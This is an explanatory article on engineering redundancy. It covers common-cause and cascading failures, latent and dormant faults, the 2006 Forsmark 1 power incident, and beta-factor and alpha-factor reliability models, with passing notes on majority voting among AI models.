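# Common-cause and independent failures, latent and active faults: what redundancy is worth in automated systems

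## Redundancy, faults and the meanings of "latent"

Redundancy means giving a system more than one way to perform a function, so that the system can still perform it when a part breaks. Airliners have several hydraulic systems, gas plants put two shutdown valves on one pipe, and some developers of AI systems ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. The method relies on the expectation that, although one part may well break, two are unlikely to be broken at the same time.

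That expectation can fail in two ways. One cause may disable several copies together, or a copy may break unnoticed, so that the spare is already gone when it is needed. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for makers of transport aircraft, defines redundancy as "the presence of more than one independent means" of performing a function. Copies that share a cause of failure, such as two pumps on one fuse, would not meet that definition.

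### Faults and failures

A failure is an event, and a fault is the resulting state. *Failures and failure analysis*, a set of teaching notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), gives the example of a shutdown valve in a gas pipeline. The valve stays open during normal production. In an emergency, the control system releases the hydraulic pressure in the valve's actuator, and a spring should close the valve. If the spring breaks, the valve has failed, and it has a fault from then until somebody replaces the spring. The fault is hidden during normal production because the valve is supposed to be open. If the hydraulic supply leaks instead, the valve closes without a signal and stops the gas, so the operators know at once.

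Computer scientists put a step between fault and failure. For Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a fault causes an error, meaning an incorrect part of the system's internal state, and a failure follows only if the error reaches the service that the user receives. Many errors never get that far. The program may overwrite the wrong value before using it, or a redundant part may absorb the damage. (The FAA uses "error" differently, for mistakes by crews, mechanics and developers.)

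Faults also differ in origin. Random hardware failures come from physical processes such as corrosion and fatigue, and engineers can describe their timing only with a probability distribution. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause in the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures, and it will recur until someone changes that cause. If the designer of the gas valve specified a spring that is too weak, fitting a new spring of the same type doesn't remove the fault, and every other valve built to the same drawing has it too. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, separates random from systematic faults, and the NTNU notes classify software faults as systematic. Redundancy protects much better against random failures, because two copies of a part wear out at different times but share any flaw in their design.

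### What independent channels are worth

When several parts can each perform the same function, engineers call each part a channel. They describe the arrangement as M-out-of-N, written MooN, where N is the number of channels and M is the number that must work. Lundteigen and Rausand (2015), in *Reliability of Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a safety function with three pressure sensors (2oo3), a small computer called a logic solver, and two shutdown valves (1oo2). The function works if at least two sensors work, the logic solver works and at least one valve closes.

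Suppose that each channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system needs the function. A 1oo2 pair fails only when both channels fail. If the failures are independent, meaning that one channel's failure doesn't change the probability of the other's, the probabilities multiply to give 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. A 2oo3 group fails when at least two of its three channels fail. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is about 3 in a million. If q is the probability that one channel fails, the exact expression is 3q²(1 − q) + q³, where the first term covers exactly two failures and the second covers all three. At q = 0.001, this is 2.998 in a million.

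The third channel therefore seems to make matters slightly worse, but it reduces false alarms. Suppose each channel also has a 1 in 1,000 chance, over some fixed period, of acting when it should not. Either channel in a 1oo2 pair can then shut the plant down by itself, whereas a 2oo3 group shuts it down only if two channels act.

| Arrangement | Fails to act on demand | Acts without cause |
|---|---|---|
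| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1oo2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| 2oo2 | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2oo3 | about 3 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 1,000,000 |

The same arithmetic shows that the logic solver is the weak point in the example from Lundteigen and Rausand. If it also fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the whole function fails slightly more often than that, and the redundant sensors and valves cannot compensate for the logic solver's failures.

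Regulators set targets that almost force designers to multiply the probabilities of separate failures. The FAA's numerical guideline for a catastrophic failure condition is an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. With narrow exceptions, the agency does not accept that a condition caused by a single failure can be that unlikely, so a manufacturer normally has to argue that several things would need to go wrong to cause it.

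The multiplication also assumes that the system can use its spare. In *Reliability Analysis Pt 2*, a Colorado State University lecture, Malaiya (2020) describes the plain parallel pair as an ideal case because it assumes that a working unit can always be distinguished from a broken one. Take a primary unit and a backup, each with a 0.7 chance of working. If the system always detects the loss of the primary and switches over successfully, the pair works with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. If detection and switchover succeed only half the time, the probability drops to 0.805. If they never succeed, it is 0.7, the same as without a backup.

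Another weakness of majority voting is that, without repairs, a voting group eventually becomes less reliable than a single module. Malaiya compares a single module with a 2oo3 group of the same modules, each failing at a constant rate of one per year, with no repairs. The chance of still working falls to 95% after about 0.05 years (19 days) for the single module and about 0.145 years (53 days) for the group. Yet the group's mean time to failure is only five-sixths of the single module's. Once each module is more likely to have failed than not, the group is less likely to be working than a single module. Voting helps while the modules are still likely to be working, so its benefit depends on testing and repair to keep them that way.

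Two assumptions carry the 1-in-a-million figure: independence, and the knowledge that every channel works at the start.

If two channels are not independent, the chance that both fail is the chance that one fails multiplied by the chance that the other fails *given that the first has failed*. If a shared weakness raises that conditional chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the pair fails on 1 demand in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if the channels were independent. If the channels always fail together, the pair is no better than one channel. Engineers call the fraction of a channel's failures that are shared the beta factor. Under the FAA's rule, which is stricter in form, any set of failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophe.

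The starting state matters just as much. A 1oo2 pair with one dead channel is a single channel, and it fails on 1 demand in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million. A 2oo3 group with one channel stuck silent needs both remaining channels to work, so it fails on about 1 demand in 500, twice as often as a single channel. For this reason, the FAA's method of calculation counts only the chance that a part fails during the flight if someone checked it at the beginning. If the part's state is unknown, the analyst must also include the chance that it failed on an earlier flight. That chance grows with the exposure time, which is the time between one moment when the part is known to work and the next.

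### Two questions in one word

People who call faults "latent" or "active" often merge two questions, whether the fault affects the system's behaviour now and whether anyone able to act knows of it. Each answer can be yes or no regardless of the other, and an ordinary car can have faults that show all four combinations.

| | Someone able to act knows | Nobody able to act knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Affects behaviour now** | A tyre goes flat on the motorway and the driver feels it | The speedometer reads too low and the driver trusts it |
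| **No effect until needed** | The spare tyre is flat and the driver has noticed | The spare tyre is flat and nobody has looked at it for years |

Avižienis and colleagues use different terms for whether a fault is producing an error and whether that error has been detected. A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise. An error is detected if a message or signal indicates its presence, and latent otherwise. The same fault can switch between dormant and active. For example, a fault in how a program handles 29 February is usually dormant for almost four years, then active for a day.

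Knowing about a fault is useful even when it has no present effect. A driver who knows that the spare tire is flat can stay close to home or buy a new one. Similarly, even when a failure doesn't affect an aircraft's performance, the FAA expects the design to give the crew any information they need to respond, for example by changing the flight plan or landing early to reduce the time in which another failure could occur.

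Redundancy tends to make faults latent. When two good channels outvote a bad one, the output stays correct and the system looks healthy to the operator. Unless the voter also reports the disagreement, the fault stays hidden, and the group has no margin left for the next failure.

### How usage differs between fields

The FAA defines a latent failure as one "that is not detected or annunciated when it occurs", where "annunciated" means signalled to the crew. This definition depends only on whether the failure is known, so the misreading speedometer and the unchecked spare would both qualify, but the spare that the driver knows to be flat would not. The wording is awkward for a failure that a computer may detect and write to a log that nobody opens until the next overhaul, because the failure has been detected but the crew still don't know about it.

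Other sources treat the two questions as one. Electropedia's *latent fault* (1999), an entry in the online edition of the International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, lists "dormant failure" as a synonym and defines both as a failure that "remains undetected during normal operation". According to the NTNU notes, safety engineers sometimes call undetected dangerous faults "dormant or hidden". Even the FAA groups latent, dormant and hidden failures together when it explains how to calculate probabilities. This causes few problems for standby equipment, because a broken part that has no effect has usually gone unnoticed too. It works badly for equipment that runs all the time and gives wrong readings, because the fault is undetected but already has an effect.

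The meaning of "latent" differs most in the study of accidents. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) examined disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, and divided the human contributions into two groups. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate adverse effect, usually by front-line staff such as pilots and control-room operators. Latent failures are decisions or actions, usually by designers, managers or maintenance staff, that may cause no harm until a local trigger combines with them. As evidence, Reason cited an analysis of 180 reports of significant events by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. It identified 387 root causes, of which, according to Reason, operators had initiated only about 8%.

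Ten years later Reason (2000), in *Human error*, used the term "latent conditions" instead. According to Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, the change followed advice from the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, who pointed out that a decision can leave a weakness in a system without being an error. The 2000 article also popularised the picture of defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up.

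Reason argues that people can find and remedy latent conditions before an accident, whereas the exact form of the next front-line mistake is hard to foresee. In 1990 he had been more guarded, conceding that the terms were still "unacceptably vague" and that the idea would lose its value if investigators could recognise latent failures only after the event. Critics have since called his cheese model simplistic. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it, partly because high-risk industries still use it. The model is of limited use for judging redundancy because it does not show whether the holes in different slices appear independently. Reason's account of how the holes arise suggests that they often do not, since one decision to cut maintenance can weaken several defences together.

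Reason sorts human contributions by who made them and how soon the harm appears, so his distinction also matches neither of the two questions in the table. Understaffing is one of his latent conditions, though everybody on the shift may know about it. At Chernobyl the operators switched off successive safety systems, which Reason classes as an active failure. In the table's terms, the disabled emergency cooling was dormant, because it had no effect until the reactor needed it, and known, because the operators had switched it off themselves.

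Here, "latent" describes whether a fault is known, as it does for the FAA. A fault is latent until a person or automatic device able to respond detects it or receives a warning of it, so a fault recorded only in an unread log is still latent. A dormant fault has no effect until the system needs the part or a trigger occurs, whether or not anyone knows of the fault. An active failure affects the system's behaviour when it occurs, whoever or whatever caused it. Reason's "latent conditions" are always given their full name. The unchecked flat spare is both latent and dormant, while the misreading speedometer is latent but not dormant.

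## How one cause disables several channels

One cause disables several channels only when something goes wrong (the root cause), the channels share something that exposes them all to it (the coupling factor), and no defence stops it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, a 2007 manual for analysts of failures in American reactors, gives the example of two pressure relief valves that did not open because somebody had set their opening pressure too high. The mistake alone would explain one bad valve, but both go wrong only if something links them, such as one technician setting both from the same wrong figure, and nobody checks either valve before the plant relies on it.

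### What counts as a common-cause failure

The Commission's database holds events from 1980 onwards, and its analysts count an event as a common-cause failure only if it meets four criteria. Two or more components must have failed, be degraded, or have a defect that would have made them fail on demand. The failures must occur close enough together in time to put the safety function in doubt. They must share a single cause and a single coupling mechanism. The cause must not be the failure of equipment outside the component's defined boundary, so two pumps that stop because the plant has lost electricity don't count.

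Failures can count as "close together" even if they happen weeks apart. Tests are often the only way to find failures in standby equipment, so the analysts use a window equal to the interval between tests plus 25%.

Finding the root cause can take several steps. In another of the Commission's examples, a pump fails because its control cabinet is damp. Humidity is the proximate cause, the one that investigators find first. A maintenance crew had not sealed the cabinet properly, which made the pump vulnerable, and a steam leak in the room later triggered the failure. If the crew had also left the next pump's cabinet unsealed, the leak could have disabled both pumps.

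Engineers can reduce either the causes of failure or the coupling between components. If better bearings halve the rate of every kind of failure in a pair of pumps, the pair fails less often, but the same fraction of the remaining failures disables both pumps. To reduce that fraction, engineers have to change what the pumps share. The analysts sort these shared features into five classes.

| Class | What the channels share | Example from the American records |
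|---|---|---|
| Quality | Manufacturing or installation work | Two diesel generators failed because a manufacturing process had left small pins in their exhaust dampers brittle |
| Design | System layout or internal parts | Two feedwater pumps lost suction because air had collected in the pipe that supplied both |
| Maintenance | Schedule, procedure or staff | A cooling-water pump's bearing overheated because pump and motor were out of line, and a second pump had the same trouble eleven days later |
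| Operation | Operating procedure or operators | All of a plant's emergency service water pumps were out of action because operators did not know that they had to reset a device after testing |
| Environment | Surroundings, or the fluid passing through | Abrasive particles in seawater wore out three of four service water pumps |

### Cascades

In a common-cause failure, the cause reaches each channel separately, whereas in a cascade it reaches one part, whose failure makes the next part fail. The Commission describes a cascade that begins when a valve in a pump's suction pipe does not open. The pump starts anyway, the water in the pipe flashes into steam, and the pump may be damaged so badly that opening the valve no longer helps. Redundant channels that share a load can also fail in a cascade. When one of two pumps stops, the other may have to work beyond its design capacity until it also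 fails.

The remedies differ. A switch that stops the pump when suction pressure drops would end the cascade, but it would do nothing about grit that wears out every pump in the plant.

A pump that has only lost its electricity is a simpler case, because it will run again when the power returns. The Commission's analysts leave both cascades and shared supplies out of their common-cause counts. They expect the plant's fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would defeat a function, to include these known dependencies already, and they don't want to count them twice. But a dependency nobody has noticed will be missing from both the fault tree and the counts. The FAA, by contrast, tells aircraft manufacturers to trace cascading effects as part of their common-cause analysis.

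### Forsmark 1, 25 July 2006

An incident at Forsmark 1, a Swedish reactor, combined common causes with a dependency of this kind. The reactor had four trains, the nuclear industry's word for channels, and any two could supply the power needed for safety. Each train had an emergency diesel generator and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) for its instruments and controls. In a UPS, a rectifier turns alternating current into direct current, which charges a battery and feeds an inverter that turns it back into alternating current. If the outside supply fails, the battery should keep the inverter running without interruption.

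The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems and Grid Interaction* (2009) gives the fullest technical account. KSU (2007), the training centre owned by the Swedish nuclear operators, published a more detailed timeline based on reports by the operator and the regulator.

At 13:20 the reactor was running at full power during maintenance in the 400-kilovolt switchyard outside, which belonged to the national grid company. Somebody opened a switch that was still live, and an arc formed across it and short-circuited two of the three phases. According to KSU, the grid company had misjudged the need for an interlock on one of the protection devices. With the interlock, the switchyard's protection would have isolated the fault after 0.1 seconds and the disturbance would have been much milder.

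The voltage at the plant's generators dropped, and their controllers pushed it back up. When breakers then disconnected the plant from the grid, the voltage overshot to about 120% of normal. *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems* (Duchac and Noël, 2011) gives the peak as 118%. The surge passed through the plant's transformers to all four trains.

Within two seconds the UPS units in trains A and B had shut down. Their protective settings were in the wrong order, so the inverters switched off at a lower voltage than the battery chargers did. If the chargers had disconnected first, the batteries could have kept feeding the inverters, and the Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that the event would have been less severe. The weakness dated from 1993, when the plant replaced rotating motor-generator sets with solid-state units. The inertia of a heavy rotating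 machine keeps it from passing on a brief surge, but the engineers who chose the replacement had not properly considered how the solid-state units would respond to one.

A second shared fault then removed another source of power. As the turbines slowed, relays should have detected the falling frequency and disconnected the generators in time for the safety equipment to switch quickly to a separate 70-kilovolt grid. The plant had replaced these relays in 2005. The new type worked correctly only if the three phases were connected in the right order, and the installers had followed incorrect markings instead of measuring. Both turbine generators had relays with this fault and stayed connected too long, so all four trains now needed their diesels.

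All four diesel generators started, but the control system had to confirm that each engine was running at the correct speed before its generator could connect to its train. Each speedometer took its power from the UPS in the same train. The generators in trains C and D connected after 24 and 37 seconds, while those in trains A and B ran without supplying power.

The two dead trains also affected the reactor's protection system, which acted when two of four channels signalled a problem. Instruments without power read zero, so trains A and B supplied the two signals needed. The reactor shut down completely, as intended, but some relief valves also opened and let out more steam than necessary. Only two of the four auxiliary feedwater pumps had power to replace the lost water, and the level fell to 1.9 metres above the top of the core. In the control room, several screens were blank, and the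 operators had no indication that half the control rods were fully inserted. They inferred from the neutron detectors that the chain reaction had stopped.

After about 22 minutes, the operators restored power to trains A and B by hand. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, they noticed that the ordinary, non-safety circuits had power and closed the breakers linking those circuits to the two trains. In KSU's analysis, they instead connected the two waiting diesel generators. In both accounts, the water level then recovered quickly. The Swedish regulator, SKI, reported in *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007) that the plant released no radioactive substances.

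The diesels in trains A and B had nothing wrong with them. Under the American counting rules, the two UPS units would probably qualify as a common-cause failure, but the two diesels would not, because they only lacked a supply from outside. Within each train, the diesel depended on the battery-backed supply, so treating the two as separate layers of defence would have overestimated the plant's safety.

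### Why the other two trains survived

The UPS units in trains C and D rode through the same disturbance, and explanations for this differ. The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes their survival to "pure chance", in the form of small random variations in the protective settings. KSU thinks small differences between the trains' circuits probably exposed C and D to a weaker surge. The manufacturer also pointed to differences in the size or waveform of the voltage. Hans-Peter Nee, a professor of power electronics, reviewed the manufacturer's report in KTH's *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006). He argued that such differences were unlikely to explain the outcome unless the undervoltage protection had behaved erratically, because the voltage had halved for 300 milliseconds before the surge and every unit should have detected that. Five years after the event,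 Duchac and Noël wrote that nobody knew why the other two diesels had escaped.

On any of these explanations, the design deserves no credit for the two units that kept running. A designer can claim credit for a difference between channels if somebody specified it and maintenance staff know to preserve it, but nobody had specified this one. If the difference was in the settings, a conscientious technician could have removed it at the next calibration by setting all four units exactly alike. After the incident, the manufacturer's tests showed that the overvoltage protection worked as expected between 85% and 110% of normal voltage. The surge was outside that range, so there was no basis for predicting how many of the four units would shut down.

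Frigyes Reisch called the failures trivial and compared the press coverage to *Much Ado About Nothing*. In *At Forsmark Multiple Safety Layers were Effective in protecting the reactor* (2006), he stressed that the reactor had shut down correctly. KSU reports an assessment by the operator and the regulator that partly supports his view. Even with all four trains lost, operators would have had time to connect the ordinary supply by hand, with a good margin before any damage to the core. If no diesel had supplied power and the 70-kilovolt grid had also been dead, they would have had 40 to 60 minutes to find another source, and some fuel damage would have been possible. A core meltdown would have been very probable only if all four trains had stayed dead for eight hours.

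The plant therefore had other margins, but its fourfold redundancy had not provided the expected protection. An event notice in the Laka Foundation's archive gives the official rating as level 2 on the international scale, which runs from 0 to 7. The incident was placed at level 1 because core cooling was more than adequate, then was raised to level 2 because a common cause had disabled two of the four inverters.

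### What the event collections show

Duchac and Noël report that another plant of very similar design had already removed the link between the UPS and the diesel's speedometer. They think the staff at Forsmark probably didn't know about the change. Olkiluoto in Finland had a similar link.

A single plant has few common-cause failures, so its engineers depend on records from elsewhere. Several countries started the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) in 1994 to pool these records. It covers components such as diesel generators, pumps, valves, batteries and circuit breakers, and its ninth phase runs until the end of 2026, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Project Report* (2025). *Erfarenheter från International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange-projektet (ICDE)* (Lindberg, Johansson and Nyman, 2008) reports that Sweden had supplied only about 8% of the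 events by 2008, so it received far more records than it contributed.

The ICDE participants' main finding about causes is that human action in operation or design, rather than manufacturing defects, seems to be the most common cause of complete failures, in which every component of a group fails. They could establish this only by collecting detailed information from the plants and combining several sources.

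Two reviews counted electrical disturbances, many of which were not common-cause failures. The Nuclear Energy Agency found 88 disturbances reported in an international incident database between 1994 and June 2008. Of these, 47% involved loss of power to safety equipment while the outside grid was still available, 32% loss of power to ordinary equipment, and 21% loss of the grid supply itself. Duchac and Noël extended the search back to the mid-1980s and found about 120 events. Human error by plant staff and contractors was the largest contributor. Faulty or wrongly set electrical protection was another large one, and both were present at Forsmark.

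These figures are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. Countries report to the database voluntarily, and the Nuclear Energy Agency warns against using the percentages in statistical calculations. The ranking of causes also depends on how far investigators looked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts usually record the proximate cause, because plants' reports often stop there. At Forsmark, a brief report might have listed two inverters tripped by overvoltage. A longer investigation would have led to the engineers who chose the settings in 1993, and analysts would have classified the event under human causes instead of equipment.

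### Which coupling each defence cuts

Every common defence against shared causes works on some coupling factors and leaves others in place.

| Defence | What it cuts | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separation by distance, walls or watertight doors | Shared location, and so fire, flooding and spray from leaks | Shared design, staff and procedures, and anything that arrives by pipe or cable |
| Diversity of equipment | Shared design and manufacture | Shared surroundings, fluids and requirements |
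| Separate power supplies | Dependence on any one supply | Disturbances upstream of all the supplies, and faults in identical supply units |
| Staggered maintenance by different staff | One person's or team's mistake, repeated on every channel | Errors in the shared procedure, drawing or spare part |

Separation could not have stopped the surge at Forsmark, because it travelled through the electrical connections. The trains also had separate power supplies, but all four took their normal power from the same disturbed network. Ten years later, the plant's operator, Forsmarks Kraftgrupp (2016), was still discussing how to divide them further. Its options included feeding one or two trains from the standby network and using a motor-generator set as a filter. The motor-generator set would bring back the kind of machine that the plant had removed in 1993. According to Reisch, the plant addressed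 the dependency inside the trains more directly by securing a direct-current supply for the diesel generators. The direct-current circuits, which the batteries fed without an inverter, had kept working throughout the incident.

Diversity is easy to credit with more than it has done. In the American event with the air in the pipe, two motor-driven feedwater pumps lost suction and a third, driven by a steam turbine, did not. This looks like a success for using different kinds of pump. But the two failed pumps drew their water from the top of the pipe, where the air had collected, and the turbine-driven pump drew from the side. With its connection at the top, it would presumably have failed too. (Whether different software designs fail independently is a separate question with its own experiments.)

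Different designs can also share a requirement. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems* (2013) warns that if designers leave a hazard out of the conditions that equipment must withstand, the resulting weakness "cannot be solved by redundancy or diversity". Many of the standards the agency had reviewed earlier set the upper limit at about 120% of normal voltage. In 2008 a surge at Olkiluoto reached 150%. Three manufacturers could build quite different power supplies to such a standard without having to show that their products could survive that surge. "Cannot" may be a little strong, since one of the three might survive by luck, but the designer could not count on that.

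Staggered maintenance only helps if somebody finds the first mistake before anyone repeats it. The two misaligned cooling-water pumps had problems eleven days apart, and the Commission classes shared staff as the link between the two problems. A different team might have aligned the second pump correctly, but it would still have used the same instructions, and the Commission accepts that writing separate procedures for identical equipment is impractical. The wrong markings at Forsmark could have misled any number of teams. An electrical measurement would have exposed them, and a test of the whole system might have too. Reisch notes that staff had tested the new electronic units individually but never together. In earlier years, the plant had been required to disconnect from the grid to test whether its own supplies took over.

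### Putting the burden of proof on the designer

No single defence covers every coupling factor, so analysts and regulators have to decide what to assume about the rest. Ordinary reliability calculations treat failures as independent by default, so an analyst who doesn't account for dependence simply multiplies their probabilities. The FAA's definition of a single failure reverses this default by counting two broken pumps as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that nothing links them.

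The definition matters because the FAA bans single failures that lead to a catastrophe. Under its fail-safe concept, manufacturers have to assume that any one element will fail during any one flight, however improbable that is. A manufacturer who cannot rule out a shared cause therefore can't argue that it would be rare. The design has to survive the loss of everything the cause might affect, including any device meant to contain the failure, because the FAA does not allow a common cause to disable both a part and its containment.

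A narrow exception covers failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude would not occur. Manufacturers are not allowed to use probability calculations to show that a failure qualifies.

To show independence, manufacturers can use partitioning, separation and isolation, and they have to examine possible errors in requirements, installation, operation and maintenance as well as physical damage. The FAA's examples of common causes include excessive voltage, and protective devices that disconnect several components because of overheating. Both resemble what happened at Forsmark. The FAA has no authority over reactors, but under its definition, four identical UPS units exposed to one surge would count as a single failure, and the designer would have to assume the loss of all four, even though some trains survived at Forsmark.

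The rule still covers only the causes that people think to examine. Forsmark's designers had not expected a surge of that size inside the plant, and a demonstration of independence could have omitted it and still looked complete. Nuclear analysts accept that they will miss some shared causes. They model the dependencies they know about and use records of past events to estimate how much the rest add to the probability of failure.

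## Calculating the effect of common causes

The beta-factor model, which began in the nuclear industry in 1974, is the simplest way to allow for shared causes that nobody has identified. It needs only one number besides the failure probability of a channel. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) reports that it remains the most widely used approach in the nuclear, railway and process industries.

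### The beta-factor model

Let Q be the probability that a channel fails on demand, from any cause. The model divides Q into two parts. A fraction β of the channel's failures come from a shared cause that makes the other channels fail too, so this part has probability βQ. The rest, (1 − β)Q, is the probability that the channel fails independently of the others.

A pair can then fail in two ways. Either a shared cause disables both channels, with probability βQ, or each channel fails for its own reasons, with probability ((1 − β)Q)². Adding the two gives:

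P(pair fails) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The sum is very slightly too high because it counts twice the rare demands on which both things happen.

Suppose Q is 1 in 1,000 and β is 5%. The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The second is (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.9 in a million. The pair therefore fails on about 51 demands in a million, about fifty times the rate of 1 in a million if failures were independent. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, so calculating the independent part more precisely does little to improve the estimate if β is a guess.

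The same split works for equipment that runs continuously. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models in the Quantification of Common Cause* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) gives the original equations, in which a channel with failure rate λ has shared failures at the rate βλ and independent failures at the rate (1 − β)λ.

### The floor on added channels

A 1oo3 group fails only if all three channels fail. The independent term becomes ((1 − β)Q)³, but the shared term is still βQ, because in this model a shared cause makes every channel fail. The table compares the two calculations for Q = 1 in 1,000.

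| Arrangement | Failures per million demands, if independent | Failures per million demands, with β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1oo2 | 1 | 50.9 |
| 1oo3 | 0.001 | 50.0 |
| 2oo3 | 3 | 52.7 |

If failures were independent, adding a third channel to a 1oo2 pair would make a 1oo3 group a thousand times more reliable than the pair. With β at 5%, the third channel removes less than 2% of the pair's failures, and adding more channels could not take the failure figure below 50. A 2oo3 group fails three times as often as the pair in the independent calculation, but only about 4% more often with β at 5%, so a designer who chooses it for its protection against false alarms gives up very little safety.

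*Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, NASA, 2025) bases the claim in its title on this floor. The formula supports the word "dominate" for most safety equipment. In the example above, shared causes account for 98% of the pair's failures. But shared causes dominate only when Q is small compared with β. Shared and separate failures contribute equally when Q = β/(1 − β)², which is about 5.5% for a β of 5%. Above that value, a pair fails mostly through separate failures, and a third channel is well worth having. If each channel fails on 10% of demands, a pair fails on 1.4% and a 1oo3 group on 0.6%.

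Common causes greatly reduce the benefit of redundancy, but "defeat", the word in Jones's title, is too strong. Jones puts common causes at typically one tenth of all failures (β = 10%). If each channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, a pair fails on about 101 demands in a million, compared with 1,000 for a single channel, so the second channel makes failure about ten times less likely. In general, the model limits the benefit of redundancy to a factor of 1/β, which is far less than multiplying the channels' failure probabilities would suggest. In the abstract, Jones makes the more careful claim that when channels are fairly reliable and common causes are significant, going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little.

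The floor is the product of β and Q, so designers can lower it by reducing either one. Using parts that fail half as often halves the floor, while adding channels does not lower it in this model.

### Why three channels need more than one number

A common-cause failure in a two-channel system disables both channels, but in a system with three or more it may disable some and not others, as when the surge at Forsmark stopped two of the four power supplies. The beta-factor model has no term for these partial failures.

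Suppose that each of three channels fails on 10 of every 100 demands, and that each pair fails together on 4. Even if these figures were measured carefully, they do not determine how often all three channels fail together. The table shows the two extremes.

| Per 100 demands | Joint failures always involve two channels | Joint failures always involve all three |
|---|---|---|
| No channel fails | 82 | 78 |
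| Exactly one fails | 6 | 18 |
| Exactly two fail | 12 | 0 |
| All three fail | 0 | 4 |
| **A 1oo3 group fails** | **0** | **4** |
| **A 2oo3 vote fails** | **12** | **4** |

In both columns, every channel fails 10 times and every pair 4 times. If all three channels fail together on *t* demands, the 2oo3 vote fails on 12 − 2*t* demands, because one triple failure replaces three separate double failures. More triple failures therefore make the 1oo3 group fail more often and the 2oo3 vote less often.

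An analyst with only the pairwise figures might set β to 40%, because a second channel fails in 40% of the cases where the first does. The beta-factor model would then predict that the 2oo3 vote fails about 5% of the time, when the true figure could be 12%. It would also predict that a 1oo3 group fails 4% of the time or slightly more, when it might never fail. The same errors are possible for any group measured only in pairs, including groups of AI models.

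To account for common causes that disable only some of the channels, analysts need a separate probability for each number of channels that fail together. For a group of three, Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, write Q₁ for the probability that a particular channel fails alone, Q₂ for a particular pair and Q₃ for all three. Each channel belongs to two pairs, so its total failure probability is Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃. If we ignore independent failures that happen to coincide, a 1oo3 group fails with probability Q₃ and a 2oo3 vote with probability 3Q₂ + Q₃. The beta-factor model amounts to setting Q₂ to zero.

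Plants rarely have enough data to estimate these probabilities directly, so analysts usually use ratios. The alpha-factor model counts each failure event once, however many channels it disables, and uses the fraction of events that disable exactly one channel (α₁), exactly two (α₂), and so on. If every joint failure in the table counts as one shared event, the left-hand column has 18 events, with α₁ = 33%, α₂ = 67% and α₃ = 0. The right-hand column has 22, with α₁ = 82%, α₂ = 0 and α₃ = 18%.

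The multiple-Greek-letter model counts channel failures instead of events. β is the fraction of a channel's failures in which at least one other channel also fails. γ is the fraction of those joint failures in which at least two others fail, and δ continues the series for a fourth channel. In the example, if joint failures always involve two channels, β is 80% and γ is 0. If they always involve three, β is 40% and γ is 100%.

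Both models can describe the same group equally well. The International Atomic Energy Agency prefers alpha factors in its *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) because analysts can get them by counting events, without knowing how often the plant called on each combination of channels. They can then multiply these ratios by the plant's own figure for Q, which is more likely to be available. The drawback is a bigger calculation, because one entry for a failed channel in the plant's fault tree becomes four entries in a group of three and eight in a group of four.

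### Values from recorded failures

Idaho National Laboratory estimates these numbers for American reactors from the pooled records of many plants, on behalf of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives averages across all kinds of component, which are the starting point for estimates of each specific kind. The table's last two columns show the failures from shared causes that those averages imply for channels with Q = 1 in 1,000.

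| Channels in the group | Events that disable all of them (1997–2015 data) | Same figure from 1991–2005 data | Failures per million demands, channels tested in turn | Failures per million demands, channels tested together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05% | 4.07% | 20.5 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.47% | 0.87% | 4.7 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.46% | 2.5 | 10 |

On these figures, a third channel cuts shared failures to between a quarter and a third of the two-channel level, and a fourth cuts them further. This is an exception to the rule that extra channels add nothing, but the gain is tiny compared with the thousandfold improvement per channel that independence would give.

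The last two columns differ because one gives a share of events and the other a share of channel failures. Out of 100 events in a pair, about 98 break one channel and 2 break both. That makes 102 broken channels, 4 of them in shared events, so about 4% of a channel's failures are shared even though only 2% of events are. The 4% figure is right when staff test both channels together. When they test the channels in turn, the standard conversion uses the 2% directly, and Ma and Kvarfordt's tables follow this convention. Copying a β from one source into another source's formula can therefore cause an error of a factor of two, even if the equipment is identical.

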